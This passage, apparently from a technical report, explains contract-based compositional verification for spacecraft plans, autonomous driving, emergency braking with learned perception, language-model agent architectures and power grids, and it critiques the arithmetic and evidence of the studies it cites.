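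The task contracts would also fail a realizability check like AGREE's. The contract for each power-consuming task assumes only that the starting charge and the duration are not negative. It guarantees that the task uses at least a certain amount of charge per second and that the battery ends between 0% and 100%. No spacecraft can meet both guarantees if the task runs long enough on a nearly empty battery.

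### Why time is easier to split than space

Splitting a plan into steps does not save computation in the same way as splitting a processor into units. The numbers of states multiply when components run side by side, but they only add up when steps run one after another. If each step can be in 1,000 states, a plan of 20 steps has only 20,000. Checking the whole plan at once is therefore often feasible if the world in which each step takes place is small.

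Splitting a plan by time saves work mostly because steps repeat. Suppose a plan has a thousand steps of ten kinds, and each step needs a model with a million states. A model of the whole plan would have a billion states, but a checker can analyse each kind once and reuse the result, so it only has to cover ten million.

Researchers have tested this on Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which someone chooses an action in each state and the outcome is partly random. In *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023) join small MDPs in a string diagram. Each box in the diagram is an MDP, and wires lead from the exits of one box to the entrances of another. The wires can also lead back, so a robot may return to a room it has left.

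Established model checkers such as Storm, which analyse a model as a whole, work efficiently up to about ten million states, according to *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024). Beyond that, they run short of memory for the table of transitions. The 2023 tool solved models with a hundred million states in between 6 and 130 seconds, and the 2024 method, built on top of Storm, handles models with billions of states. These gains in model size depend on how the model is built, and in the 2023 experiments, splitting a model into smaller boxes did not always help.

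Checking step by step is hard because the best choice within one step depends on what comes later. In an example from Watanabe and colleagues' 2024 paper, a robot is in a room with two doors. One way of acting takes it through the first door with probability 0.2 and through the second with probability 0.4. Another way gives 0.3 and 0.1. If the robot never comes back, the second way is better only if the robot is more than three times as likely to succeed after leaving through the first door as through the second, which nobody can tell from the room alone.

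The 2023 tool dealt with this by collecting the results of all the relevant ways of acting, of which there may be very many. The 2024 method keeps only the results on the Pareto curve, where no alternative raises the chance of reaching one door without lowering the chance of reaching another. There can still be exponentially many of these, so the method bounds the curve from below and above with approximations that need only a few points. It then replaces the room with a tiny model that has the same entrances and exits, and repeats the process for groups of rooms.

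For a safety certificate, the target would be a failure instead of a goal, and the environment would make the choices. The upper approximation would then bound the probability of failure however the environment behaves. Dalrymple and colleagues place this kind of result at level 9 of their scale. When probabilities matter, the contract between two steps has to state how likely each exit is, not just a yes-or-no condition, and a step with many exits has a curve with equally many dimensions.

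Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues do not cover parts that run in parallel, which they expect would need a much richer interface. Earlier work handles parallel parts with assume-guarantee contracts, but a program cannot always find these contracts automatically. Watanabe and colleagues add that experts in a field often have a good idea of what the contract should be.

### Verifying each kind of road once

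A car's route is also a sequence, and it contains the same kinds of road again and again. DeCastro, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017) used this structure in *Compositional and Contract-based Verification for Autonomous Driving on Road Networks* to certify driving controllers over parts of Manhattan. They built a library of local road models, such as intersections and stretches of road, verified each one separately, and joined them with contracts. An intersection's contract might assume that a car arrives in its lane at no more than 30 km/h, and every road leading to the intersection would have to guarantee this.

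*Contract-based safety verification for autonomous driving* (Liebenwein, 2018) describes how the software produced these contracts during verification, so nobody had to guess them in advance. For each piece of road, the program computes reachable sets, which show where the car can get to without hitting anything, and derives the contract from them. Computing these sets takes much less work for one junction than for a whole city. If a city builds a junction with an unfamiliar shape, the engineers add one model to the library and don't have to verify the rest again.

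The contracts apply to controllers as well as roads, so the library covers more than one make of car. Any controller that satisfies the controller contract counts as safe on every road in the library. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the work, suggests that road administrators and mapping companies could issue the results as safety certificates for roads. An action certificate could similarly consist of a route and a proof that the system's controller meets the contract, and the checker would look up the route's roads in the library.

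Other traffic is harder to put in a library. In Liebenwein's method, two programs take turns. One searches for traffic scenarios that violate the current contract, and the other updates the contract to exclude the collisions found. In *Counterexample-Guided Safety Contracts for Autonomous Driving*, DeCastro, Liebenwein and colleagues use the resulting contracts as design requirements for a car's controller. The search uses gradients to repeatedly adjust a scenario so that a collision becomes more likely, and it can overlook dangerous scenarios. The guarantee also holds only relative to a probabilistic model of how other drivers behave.

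The more recent *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) splits driving into types of situation, such as an open road ahead or a merge with traffic that has priority. Each vehicle makes decisions based on what it can see locally. According to the paper, the whole system is safe if the vehicles involved drive safely in each type of situation, so the number of proofs depends on the number of types and not on the size of the city. The result requires all the vehicles involved to drive safely, but a manufacturer can promise this only for its own cars.

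### What the next step needs to know

Splitting a plan by time is sound only if the variables that one step passes to the next capture everything about the past that affects what can happen later. If two histories end with the same values of those variables, but something can happen after one that cannot happen after the other, a variable is missing.

In the spacecraft study, for example, the thrusters have to warm up before they fire, and Rouquette and colleagues model heating and firing as separate steps. None of their five variables records the thrusters' temperature. This does no harm in the five-step schedule, where firing comes immediately after heating. If a planner moved a long downlink between the two, the thrusters could cool, but the contracts would still fit together.

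Adding a temperature variable would solve that problem with little extra work. The problem is harder when a step starts something that keeps acting on its own, such as a valve left open, a loan that accrues interest or a program that an AI agent leaves running between two tool calls. The contract of every later step then has to allow for the unfinished process, even if the step is otherwise unrelated to it. Ten such processes, each either running or stopped, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations on top of everything else the plan has to record, which brings back the state explosion.

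Splitting a plan by time therefore works best when each step passes only a few numbers to the next and completes its task before the next begins. Spacecraft operations come close to this because the spacecraft works alone and does one task at a time. Driving fits less well because other drivers' actions continue past the point where one road model ends and another starts.

### Safe plans that fail the check

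Each contract must cover the worst case for its own step. Chaining the contracts adds these worst cases together, even if they cannot all happen on the same trip.

Suppose a satellite's battery holds at most 100 points of charge. The satellite uses 2 points for each step in sunlight and 4 for each step in the Earth's shadow, where it needs heating. Its orbit keeps it in shadow for at most half of the steps. A plan of 30 steps then uses at most 15 × 2 + 15 × 4 = 90 points, so it is safe if the battery starts full. But if the contract for each step guarantees only that the step uses at most 4 points, the composed contract requires 30 × 4 = 120 points, and the checker rejects the plan. The longest plan it could accept has 25 steps.

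The error grows with the length of the plan. At 10 steps, the contracts ask for 40 points when the plan needs at most 30, which hardly matters on a full battery. (Failure probabilities add up over a long plan in a similar way.)

Incer and colleagues measured the effect in a small digital filter that multiplies three numbers by constants and adds the results. The contracts gave a maximum rounding error of 0.769, about 12% higher than the 0.688 found by trying every possible input. They attribute the difference to worst cases that may not occur together, and consider the overestimate acceptable because trying every input takes far more computation. Rouquette and colleagues also found that the ranges for the battery charge widened towards the end of a schedule, where no later step constrained them. They suggest comparing the contracts with simulations.

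One remedy is to have each step also pass on the satellite's position in its orbit. The composed contract could then account for the limit on time in shadow, and the checker would accept all 30 steps. The extra information makes the interface larger, so the designer has to choose between more computation and more false alarms.

The other remedy is to measure the battery during the plan. The satellite could submit a certificate for each block of ten steps and read the battery before each block. Each block needs 40 points in the worst case. If half of each block is in shadow, the satellite uses 30 points per block and starts the three blocks with 100, 70 and 40 points. Every block passes, so the satellite completes the plan that the checker rejected as a whole. In the asteroid mission, observing does the same for navigation by reducing the uncertainty that every change of orientation adds.

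Checking a plan in blocks works only if the satellite will be safe when the checker refuses the next block. This is easy to ensure if the satellite can stop and recharge. If a plan passes a point of no return, such as a burn that commits the spacecraft to a landing, its certificate must cover everything up to the next safe state, and the margins keep adding up until then.

### The price of a new kind of step

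Fitting the contracts together is the fastest part of checking a plan. In the spacecraft study, it took about a hundredth of a second per combination, and Pacti can redo it whenever someone changes the order of the steps. Decomposing a plan is also easier than decomposing hardware or software, because whoever writes the plan has already divided it into steps. Someone still has to choose the variables that the steps pass on and find the right limits for each step.

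Establishing those limits takes a lot of work. Rouquette and colleagues write that engineers find it hard and time-consuming to verify and validate the task models that planning software uses. Pacti also accepts only linear inequalities, which suit a battery that drains at a bounded rate but not every physical process. In the aircraft study, heat flow depends on the fuel's flow rate multiplied by its temperature, so Rouquette and colleagues had to fix the flow rates and repeat the analysis for many values.

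Someone also has to check that each step satisfies its contract, which Incer and colleagues list among the things Pacti cannot do. The spacecraft study had nothing to check yet, because its contracts were draft requirements for a spacecraft that engineers had not yet designed. The MIT group did check its road models, and because the models are kept in a library, every route that uses a model can reuse its check.

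Measurements have to provide the evidence that the assumptions hold in the world. A spacecraft's operators can monitor its battery charge and lower the limits as its solar panels age. Assumptions about traffic are harder to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that discovers a rarely used shortcut through a warehouse. The robot's world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that world models store verified local controllers as reusable parts, each with a measure of its reliability, and that the verifier treat such a route as uncertified until there is more data.

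A plan built entirely from steps in such a library could be certified in less than a second. If even one step is not in the library, someone must first model it, prove its contract and gather the evidence for its assumptions. An AI system that had to act quickly would therefore have a reason to use familiar steps, which may be a useful side effect, but the library would be of little help with a problem that nobody has solved before.

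## Emergency braking with learned perception

Many driver-assistance systems use a neural network to interpret camera images. Because such a network is sometimes wrong, engineers cannot guarantee that it always measures the distance to the car ahead correctly. At best, they can show that it does so in, say, 99% of cases. They can write that figure into a contract, but combining such figures takes more care than combining guarantees that always hold.

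*ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulations and outside evidence into one claim about a whole system. The paper demonstrates the tool on automatic emergency braking, which slows a car when it gets too close to the one in front. The car has three main components. The perception system estimates the distance to the car in front using radar, laser and camera readings, taking the median of the three. The control system turns the estimate into a throttle or brake command, and the actuator carries it out.

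### Interfaces, contracts and evidence

Users of ScenicProver describe components in an extension of Scenic, a programming language for generating random traffic scenes. Each component has a declared interface that lists its inputs from other components, the values it senses in the environment, its outputs and its actions. The component can be readable code or a black box such as a neural network, as long as the simulator can run it.

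The contracts use an extension of linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "next". The extension covers runs of finite length and allows numerical calculations. For example, the control system's contract requires the system to brake fully at every step where the measured distance is at most a danger threshold plus 0.1 metres.

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

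- a proof that covers every possible run, which the proof assistant Lean 4 checks;
- a test, in which the tool simulates random runs and counts how many satisfy the contract;
- an assumption, for which the user enters a probability and a confidence level, for example from a manufacturer's data sheet.

A test result also has two numbers. Suppose the tool reports that a contract holds with a probability of at least 95%, at 99.9% confidence. The 95% is a lower bound on the share of runs in which the component satisfies its contract. The 99.9% confidence means that if someone repeated the whole series of tests many times, at least 99.9% of the resulting bounds would be correct.

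It takes many tests to show that a component meets its contract with high probability. A component that meets its contract in less than 99% of runs has less than a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n random tests in a row. This bound falls below one in a thousand at n = 688, so 688 passes without a failure establish with 99.9% confidence that the component meets its contract in at least 99% of runs. At the same confidence, establishing a 99.9% success rate takes 6,905 passes, and establishing a failure rate of at most one in a billion takes about 6.9 billion.

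### Adding up failures

Suppose three contracts each hold with probability 0.99. Each fails in at most 1% of runs, so at most 3% of runs contain a failure, even if no two failures ever coincide. All three contracts therefore hold together with probability at least 0.97. This rule is called the union bound:

P(all contracts hold) ≥ 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where fᵢ is the probability that contract i fails. It doesn't require the failures to be independent.

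ScenicProver uses the union bound to combine the contracts of different components. It multiplies their confidence levels, which assumes that the tests were independent but allows the components to fail together. For two results at 99.9% confidence, the product is 99.8%, and applying the union bound to the confidence levels instead would give the same figure to one decimal place.

A contract can also have a high probability because its assumption rarely holds, since any run in which the assumption fails satisfies the contract. If a contract for the brakes assumes a dry road and only 1% of the simulated roads are dry, at least 99% of runs satisfy the contract even if the brakes never work. The union bound prevents this from producing a false guarantee. The assumption holds with probability 0.01 and the contract with probability 0.99, so the lower bound on the probability that the brakes work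 is 0.01 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.

For long plans, the union bound soon becomes useless. With an error probability of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, it gives 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, which Dalrymple and colleagues use, gives about 0.37 for the same numbers. The true figure depends on how the errors are related:

| Relation between the errors | Chance that all 1,000 steps are correct |
|---|---|
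| No two errors ever occur in the same run | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 36.8% |
| Errors at all steps always occur together | 99.9% |

In all three cases, each step goes wrong in 0.1% of runs. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ is safe to use if ε is an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step *given that all the earlier steps were correct*. An engineer who has measured only the average error rate at each step doesn't know whether this condition holds, and can rely only on the union bound. The checker then has to add up worst cases that may never occur together, as with the battery margins in the satellite plan.

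### The braking study

Vin and colleagues wanted to show that the car always stays more than 5 metres behind the one in front. They gave the components these contracts:

- perception: the distance estimate is within 0.1 metres of the true distance;
- control: if the estimate is at most the danger threshold plus 0.1 metres, the command is to brake fully;
- actuator: full braking reduces the speed by a fixed amount at each time step until the car stops.

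If the true distance falls to the danger threshold, the estimate is at most 0.1 metres higher, so the control system brakes and the rear car slows down. A Lean proof shows that this keeps the rear car more than 5 metres from the car in front, provided that both cars stay within certain speed and acceleration limits and the rear car starts from rest far enough back.

Vin and colleagues proved the control contract in Lean. For the actuator, they assumed a probability of 99% at 99.9% confidence, reasoning that a carmaker could measure braking separately. They also assumed an accurate speedometer. They analysed the remaining component, the perception system, in two ways.

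The simpler analysis simulated random traffic in all conditions. The other used guarantees that sensor manufacturers might give, that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide and that the laser is equally accurate in clear weather. When both conditions hold, two of the three distance readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so the median is too, whatever the camera's reading. This proof covered 35% of the scenarios, and Vin and colleagues spent all their simulation time on the other 65%. ScenicProver then added the runs covered by the proof to the runs that had passed a test.

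The table shows the lower bounds for the whole car, with 99.8% confidence after eight hours:

| Time spent testing | All conditions simulated | Sensor guarantees used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27.87% | 49.12% |
| 15 minutes | 82.62% | 93.27% |
| 1 hour | 90.49% | 93.10% |
| 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Using the sensor guarantees thus gave a higher bound in 15 minutes than the simpler analysis gave in eight hours. The perception contract held with probability at least 95.59% and the actuator contract with at least 99%, so by the union bound, both held with probability at least 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459, which is the final figure.

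### What the comparison measured

The evidence in Vin and colleagues' appendix shows that the simpler analysis also used the separate contracts for control and actuator, and used simulations only to test the perception contract, although they describe it as testing the system as a whole. A test of the whole car would count a failure only when the gap fell to 5 metres or less. Many perception errors would not cause that, since underestimating the distance makes the car brake early. Such a test might have given a higher bound than either analysis. The study therefore shows the benefit of using sensor guarantees, but not that splitting the car into components is better than testing it whole.

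The raw counts are also puzzling. The perception system passed 93.88% of the completed runs in the simpler analysis, but 96.43% in the analysis that used the guarantees. If the guarantees hold in the simulator and both analyses draw the same kinds of scenario, these percentages estimate the same quantity, and with thousands of runs in each, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. This difference accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points by which the final bound improved, and the rest comes from a narrower margin of statistical error. Vin and colleagues do not explain why the pass rates differ. One possibility is that the simulated radar and laser sometimes broke the guarantees that the proof relied on, in which case the higher bound is too optimistic.

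The study used no neural network. The simulated camera reports the true distance plus a little random noise, and the radar and laser are similar stand-ins. ScenicProver can test a real camera network in the same way, but the study doesn't show how well the perception system would perform with one. The result also applies only to the simulated car, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

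With a bound of 94.59%, the car could still get too close in about one run in 18. Much better bounds would take far more simulation. The simpler analysis completed 4,153 samples in eight hours. At that rate, the same computer would need about 1,500 years to complete the 6.9 billion failure-free runs needed to bound the failure rate at one in a billion.

### When fog defeats two sensors

If a car has two redundant sensors that each fail on 1% of drives, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of drives only if their failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues state this condition when they give the calculation for redundant components.

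Suppose, though, that 2% of drives are foggy and that each sensor fails on 40% of foggy drives and 0.2% of the others. Each sensor still fails on about 1% of all drives. But even if the two fail independently within the fog, both fail on 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32% of drives, which is 32 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. An engineer who knows only those overall rates can be sure only that both sensors fail together on at most 1% of drives.

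A shared cause of failure has the opposite effect when the system needs every component to work. If three components each fail on 1% of drives and always fail together, the system works on 99% of drives, compared with 97% if their failures never coincide. A checker can therefore add up failure probabilities without knowing what causes the failures, but it should not multiply them to estimate how often a component and its backup both fail.

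In the braking study, the radar fails with narrow cars, the laser fails in rain or snow, and the camera's noise is the same in all weather. A real camera, however, often has trouble in the same weather as a laser, and the median of three readings can be badly wrong if two of the readings are.

One solution is to write separate contracts for foggy and clear weather and weight each by how often that weather occurs. ScenicProver supports this kind of combination. But the engineers have to anticipate fog and know reliably how often it occurs.

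### A neural network on the runway

An earlier case study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), did use a real neural network. The network, TaxiNet, takes a picture of the runway and estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The study replaced the network and its camera with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position, measured on 11,108 images. It combined the table with models of the controller and the aircraft's motion to calculate the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line. The table's size depends on how many different estimates the network can give, not on how many parameters it has.

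The network put the aircraft in the correct one of five position classes for 62% of the images. Its accuracy ranged from 25% in one class to 84% in another, a variation that a single average would have hidden. The table also treats errors as independent. A skid mark that causes an error in one image may well cause a similar error in the next, and a run of similar errors is more likely to steer the aircraft off the runway.

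Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, also describes an analysis without probabilities. It computes the weakest assumption about the network's estimates that keeps the aircraft safe, much as L* did for the bank. The assumption allows harmless errors. For example, if the aircraft is well to one side of the centre line and pointing well to that side, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: the correct one, one that understates the distance by one class, and one that understates the angle by one class.

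Pasareanu doubts that anyone can prove the network satisfies this assumption, because there are too many parameters and lighting conditions. Instead, a monitor checks the estimates while the aircraft is moving and switches to a safe state if they violate the assumption. This protects the aircraft, but an inaccurate network makes it stop more often.

### Chance and choice in the same model

ScenicProver draws its scenarios at random, but other drivers, attackers and the AI system choose their actions. An AI system that compares thousands of plans and picks the one with the best predicted result may pick one whose prediction is wrong. A component that works in 99% of random scenarios may fail much more often in the scenarios the system selects.

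Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Assume−Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2010), developed a method for models that contain both random events and choices. Its basic rule extends the one for the assistant and the bank:

- whatever choices are made, M₂ satisfies A with probability at least p;
- in any system where A holds with probability at least p, M₁ satisfies G with probability at least q;
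- therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G with probability at least q.

For example, let M₂ be the perception system and A the statement that its estimates are accurate for the whole drive, with p = 0.98. Let M₁ be the rest of the car. The car never hits anything if the estimates are accurate, and if they aren't, a bumper sensor still stops it in time with probability 0.9. The probability of a collision is then at most 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so q = 0.998. The 0.9 has to hold however the perception system fails, so the model is wrong if fog that makes perception fail also disables the bumper sensor.

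A model checker checks the second line of the rule by searching for a way to make all the choices so that A has a probability of at least 0.98 and G has a probability below 0.998. If there is none, the statement is true. This is called multi-objective model checking because it places conditions on several probabilities at once. A and G are both finite-state machines, so the checker can use the small machine for A in place of the whole of M₂.

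In a longer version of the work, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the method worked on several large case studies, including some for which conventional probabilistic verification was infeasible. At first, people had to write the assumptions themselves. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2010) then automated that step in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*.

The method assumes the model's probabilities are known, although engineers usually have to estimate them from data. Later research considers models whose probabilities are unknown parameters, as in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025), or uncertain, as in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026).

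### Three layers for language-model agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, want to apply probabilistic contracts to agents that use a language model to plan and act. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed, without disturbing anyone during rest periods. The plan has to pass three layers:

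- The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those for which the robot is certified. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor.
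- The functional layer controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If a lower layer cannot continue safely, for example because someone has moved the furniture, it reports back and the user layer revises the plan.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no agent can be certified with fewer than three layers. The plan is written before anyone knows the state of the corridor, and the robot's path isn't known until it moves, so the checks have to happen at different times. One could object that a single program might do all three checks in turn. They reply that such a program still has three layers, but with hidden boundaries that make it harder to audit. This reply makes their claim hard to refute but also weaker than it sounds, because the claim then means only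 that the checks must happen in three stages and that inspectors should be able to examine each one.

They calculate the probability of safe operation with the chain rule:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

where U, O and F are the events that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. The formula is exact and doesn't assume independence, because each factor takes account of what the earlier layers have done. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ is valid under the same condition.

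In a worked example with made-up but plausible numbers, the three layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the union bound guarantees that all three succeed with probability at least 0.77. If the user layer filters out plans that would have caused trouble later, the second and third layers' success probabilities, given that the earlier layers succeeded, might rise to 0.94 and 0.96. The chain rule then gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. Bensalem and colleagues stress that only measurements can show whether the filtering helps this much.

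The example contains two mistakes. First, a second exact formula gives 0.826 instead of 0.857, so the assumed probabilities are inconsistent with one another. Second, Bensalem and colleagues add the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together to 0.77 and present the result, 0.83, as a lower bound. The sum is actually an upper bound, because it exceeds the exact value by the probability that all three layers fail at once. A checker that relied on it would overstate the robot's safety.

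### Why the layer probabilities are hard to measure

The proposal is not backed by experiments, and Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds a target for certification rather than certificates ready for use. The main difficulty is that standard statistical methods assume independent tests, but each step a language-model agent takes depends on earlier ones. Suppose an agent completes ten tasks of 100 steps each without a failure. If the 1,000 steps were independent, they would establish a success rate of at least 99.7% per step at 95% confidence. If the steps of a task always succeed or fail together, there are only ten independent tests, which establish a rate of at least 74%. Bensalem and colleagues list several statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, but none that also handles different kinds of layers and failures with a shared cause.

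Small errors in the estimates also add up. If each of the three factors in the example were 0.02 lower, the result would fall from 0.857 to 0.804. If each estimate has a confidence level of 95%, the union bound guarantees only 85% confidence that all three are right.

One language model may run several layers, so a single misleading prompt could make them all fail. According to Bensalem and colleagues, this makes the bounds too pessimistic but still valid. That is true for their definition of safety, which requires every layer to succeed. If a designer instead relies on one layer to catch another's mistakes, the bounds would be too optimistic, as with the two sensors in fog. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different language models for different layers, but note that leading models share much of their training data. A functional layer based on a separate model of the robot's physics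 would be more independent.

The estimates also go out of date. When the developer updates the language model, the contracts can stay the same, but someone has to measure all the probabilities again. Conditions in the building may also drift from those in the tests. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly false. This requires a way to measure how far one behaviour is from another, which exists for speeds and times but not for the meaning of a plan.

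### The costs of statistical evidence

Simulating the perception system took eight hours, so no checker could repeat the tests for every plan. It would have to reuse earlier results, which apply only if the plan leads to the kinds of scenario the tests covered. Other components can take little effort to check. The proof about the control system, for example, covers every possible input, so it needs checking only once.

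Combining the probabilities takes one line of arithmetic, but proving that the contracts keep the car more than 5 metres away was much harder. The proof involves products of variables, and no algorithm can decide all statements of that type. Vin and colleagues had to write several of the Lean proofs by hand and describe some as "highly non-trivial".

Vin and colleagues also did the decomposition by hand, using the car's existing structure and dividing the scenarios according to what they knew about radar and laser sensors. Without that knowledge, they could not have left 35% of the scenarios out of the simulation.

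The assumptions about the world are the largest source of uncertainty. The result depends on the sensor manufacturers' guarantees, the 99% figure for the brakes, the mix of traffic scenarios and the accuracy of the simulator, and the study tested none of these against real cars. If the carmaker retrains the camera network, it only has to repeat the perception tests, and it can skip those for wide cars in clear weather because the radar and laser are enough there.

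## Electric power grids and tightly coupled dynamics

Every power station on a grid affects the voltage at other stations, and their reactions affect it in turn, often within a fraction of a second. Contracts for such components are circular, because each component's guarantee relies on the guarantees of others. Contracts for the parts of a processor are circular too, but the processor's clock ticks put the steps of the proof in order, and a grid has no equivalent. Whether the grid's contracts still prove the whole system safe depends on how strongly its components affect one another. On 28 April 2025, a chain of reactions between power stations blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal, although grid operators had calculated that morning that the system was secure.

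### How much coupling a proof can tolerate

Let x₁ and x₂ be the sizes of two components' deviations from normal operation, and suppose their contracts are:

x₁ ≤ 1 + g × x₂

x₂ ≤ 1 + g × x₁

Each component deviates by at most 1 on its own, plus g times the deviation of the other. The number g is called the gain. Putting the second line into the first gives x₁ ≤ 1 + g + g²x₁. If g is less than 1, this rearranges to

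x₁ ≤ 1 / (1 − g)

and the same limit applies to x₂.

| Gain g | Limit on each deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | none |

At g = 1, the calculation yields only x₁ ≤ 2 + x₁, which is true of any number. Control engineers call the requirement g < 1 the small-gain condition. If the two gains differ, their product must be less than 1. For the purposes of a proof, coupling is tight when the gain is near or above 1.

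Tight coupling also makes errors in the measured gain more serious. Suppose the true gain is 10% higher than measured. If the measured gain is 0.5, the true gain is 0.55, and the limit rises from 2 to 2.2. If the measured gain is 0.9, the true gain is 0.99, and the limit rises from 10 to 100.

In a network, many weak influences can add up to a strong one. Suppose that each of ten components affects the other nine with a gain of 0.2, and that outside disturbances push each component by at most 1. Any two components alone would keep their deviations within 1.25. With all ten, each component receives a total gain of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is more than 1, so the contracts give no limit on the deviations. If the gain were 0.1, the total would be 0.9 and the limit would be 10. In general, the contracts give a limit only if a disturbance shrinks as it spreads, counting every route back to its source.

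A system that fails the small-gain condition may still be safe, because the contracts record only the size of each influence and not its sign. Let x₁ now be how far a room is above its normal temperature and x₂ how far its heater is above its normal output, and suppose that x₁ = 1 + 2x₂ and x₂ = 1 − 2x₁. Each variable affects the other with a gain of 2, so the contracts give no limit. But the heater turns down when the room gets warmer, and the system settles at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = −0.2.

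Circular reasoning can fail in continuous time. For example, two quantities x and y might start at zero, with x growing at the rate √y and y at the rate √x. Each stays at zero if the other does, so a circular argument would conclude that both stay at zero. But both can also grow as t²/4, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. Circular reasoning about bounds of this kind is sound for equations without such steep points, but that result does not cover a switch that suddenly disconnects a power plant.

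### Certificates for networks of components

A barrier function is the continuous-time counterpart of an inductive invariant. It assigns each state a number that is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the system's equations must prevent that number from falling below zero. For systems described by polynomials, software can search for a barrier function using sums of squares, which are never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 is never negative because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. Finding the squares takes an optimisation program, but a checker only has to multiply them out and compare the result with the original polynomial.

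The search soon becomes too large for a whole network. For polynomials of degree four, the program uses a matrix with 10 rows for 3 variables, 5,151 for 100 and 501,501 for 1,000.

Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas (2023), in *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems*, split the search for barrier functions between components. Earlier methods also built one barrier function per component and then tested a version of the small-gain condition, but it was unclear what to do if the test failed. In the new method, components revise their contracts when these don't fit together. Each component works out how much disturbance it can tolerate from its neighbours, and the neighbours then try to stay within that limit.

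One example is a ring of identical heated rooms that start between 24 and 26 degrees and have to stay between 20 and 30. In the first round, the program finds that a room stays within its limits if both neighbours stay between 22.9 and 27.1 degrees. The neighbours are only guaranteed to stay between 20 and 30, so the contracts don't fit. The program makes 22.9 to 27.1 the new target for every room. In the second round, each room is guaranteed to stay between 23.8 and 26.2 if its neighbours stay between 23.3 and 26.7, so the contracts fit. The calculation involves three variables however many rooms there are.

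However, the equations printed in the study do not support this result. When every room is at 25 degrees, the printed control rule turns the heating off. Since it is −1 degree outside, all the rooms cool. Solving the printed equations gives a final temperature of about 12 degrees. The rule is probably missing a term. A checker that tested the certificate against the printed model would reject it.

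The other example is a line of four vehicles in which each follower reacts to the vehicle ahead. The negotiation starts with the last vehicle, which is safe if the speed of the vehicle ahead differs from the leader's by at most 0.86 (the study gives no units). To stay within that limit, the vehicle ahead needs a tighter limit on the one in front of it. The first follower needs a difference of at most 0.14, which always holds because the vehicle ahead of it is the leader.

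These figures suggest that the method could not certify a fifth vehicle. With five vehicles, the first follower would have to stay within 0.14 of the leader's speed, but the example lets followers start with a difference of up to 0.16. A failed negotiation would not prove the longer line unsafe. Tan and colleagues stress that it means only that the program found no certificate of the permitted form, and they suggest treating several components as one and trying again.

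They report no run times and did not run a whole-network search for comparison. The room example shows that the calculation need not grow with the network if the components are identical, but a real grid contains many kinds of power plant.

Neural networks can represent functions that polynomials of manageable size cannot. In *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023), Songyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to certify that each component settles down despite disturbances from its neighbours. They applied the method to vehicle platoons, drone formations and power systems, and reused certificates from small networks on larger ones with a similar structure. Some of the same researchers later trained barrier functions to prevent collisions in small groups of robots and used them in much larger swarms. A trained function may satisfy the required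 conditions at every training point but violate them between those points, so a separate program must verify it for all states before it counts as a proof.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

A grid has to supply enough power and keep its voltage within limits. The voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line absorbs reactive power when it is heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded (Bialek 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

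Conventional power stations in Spain adjusted their reactive power to control the voltage. Most wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When such a plant produced less power, it also absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage.

The main account of the blackout comes from a panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. According to the panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the blackout was the most severe in the European power system in over 20 years and the first caused by rising voltage.

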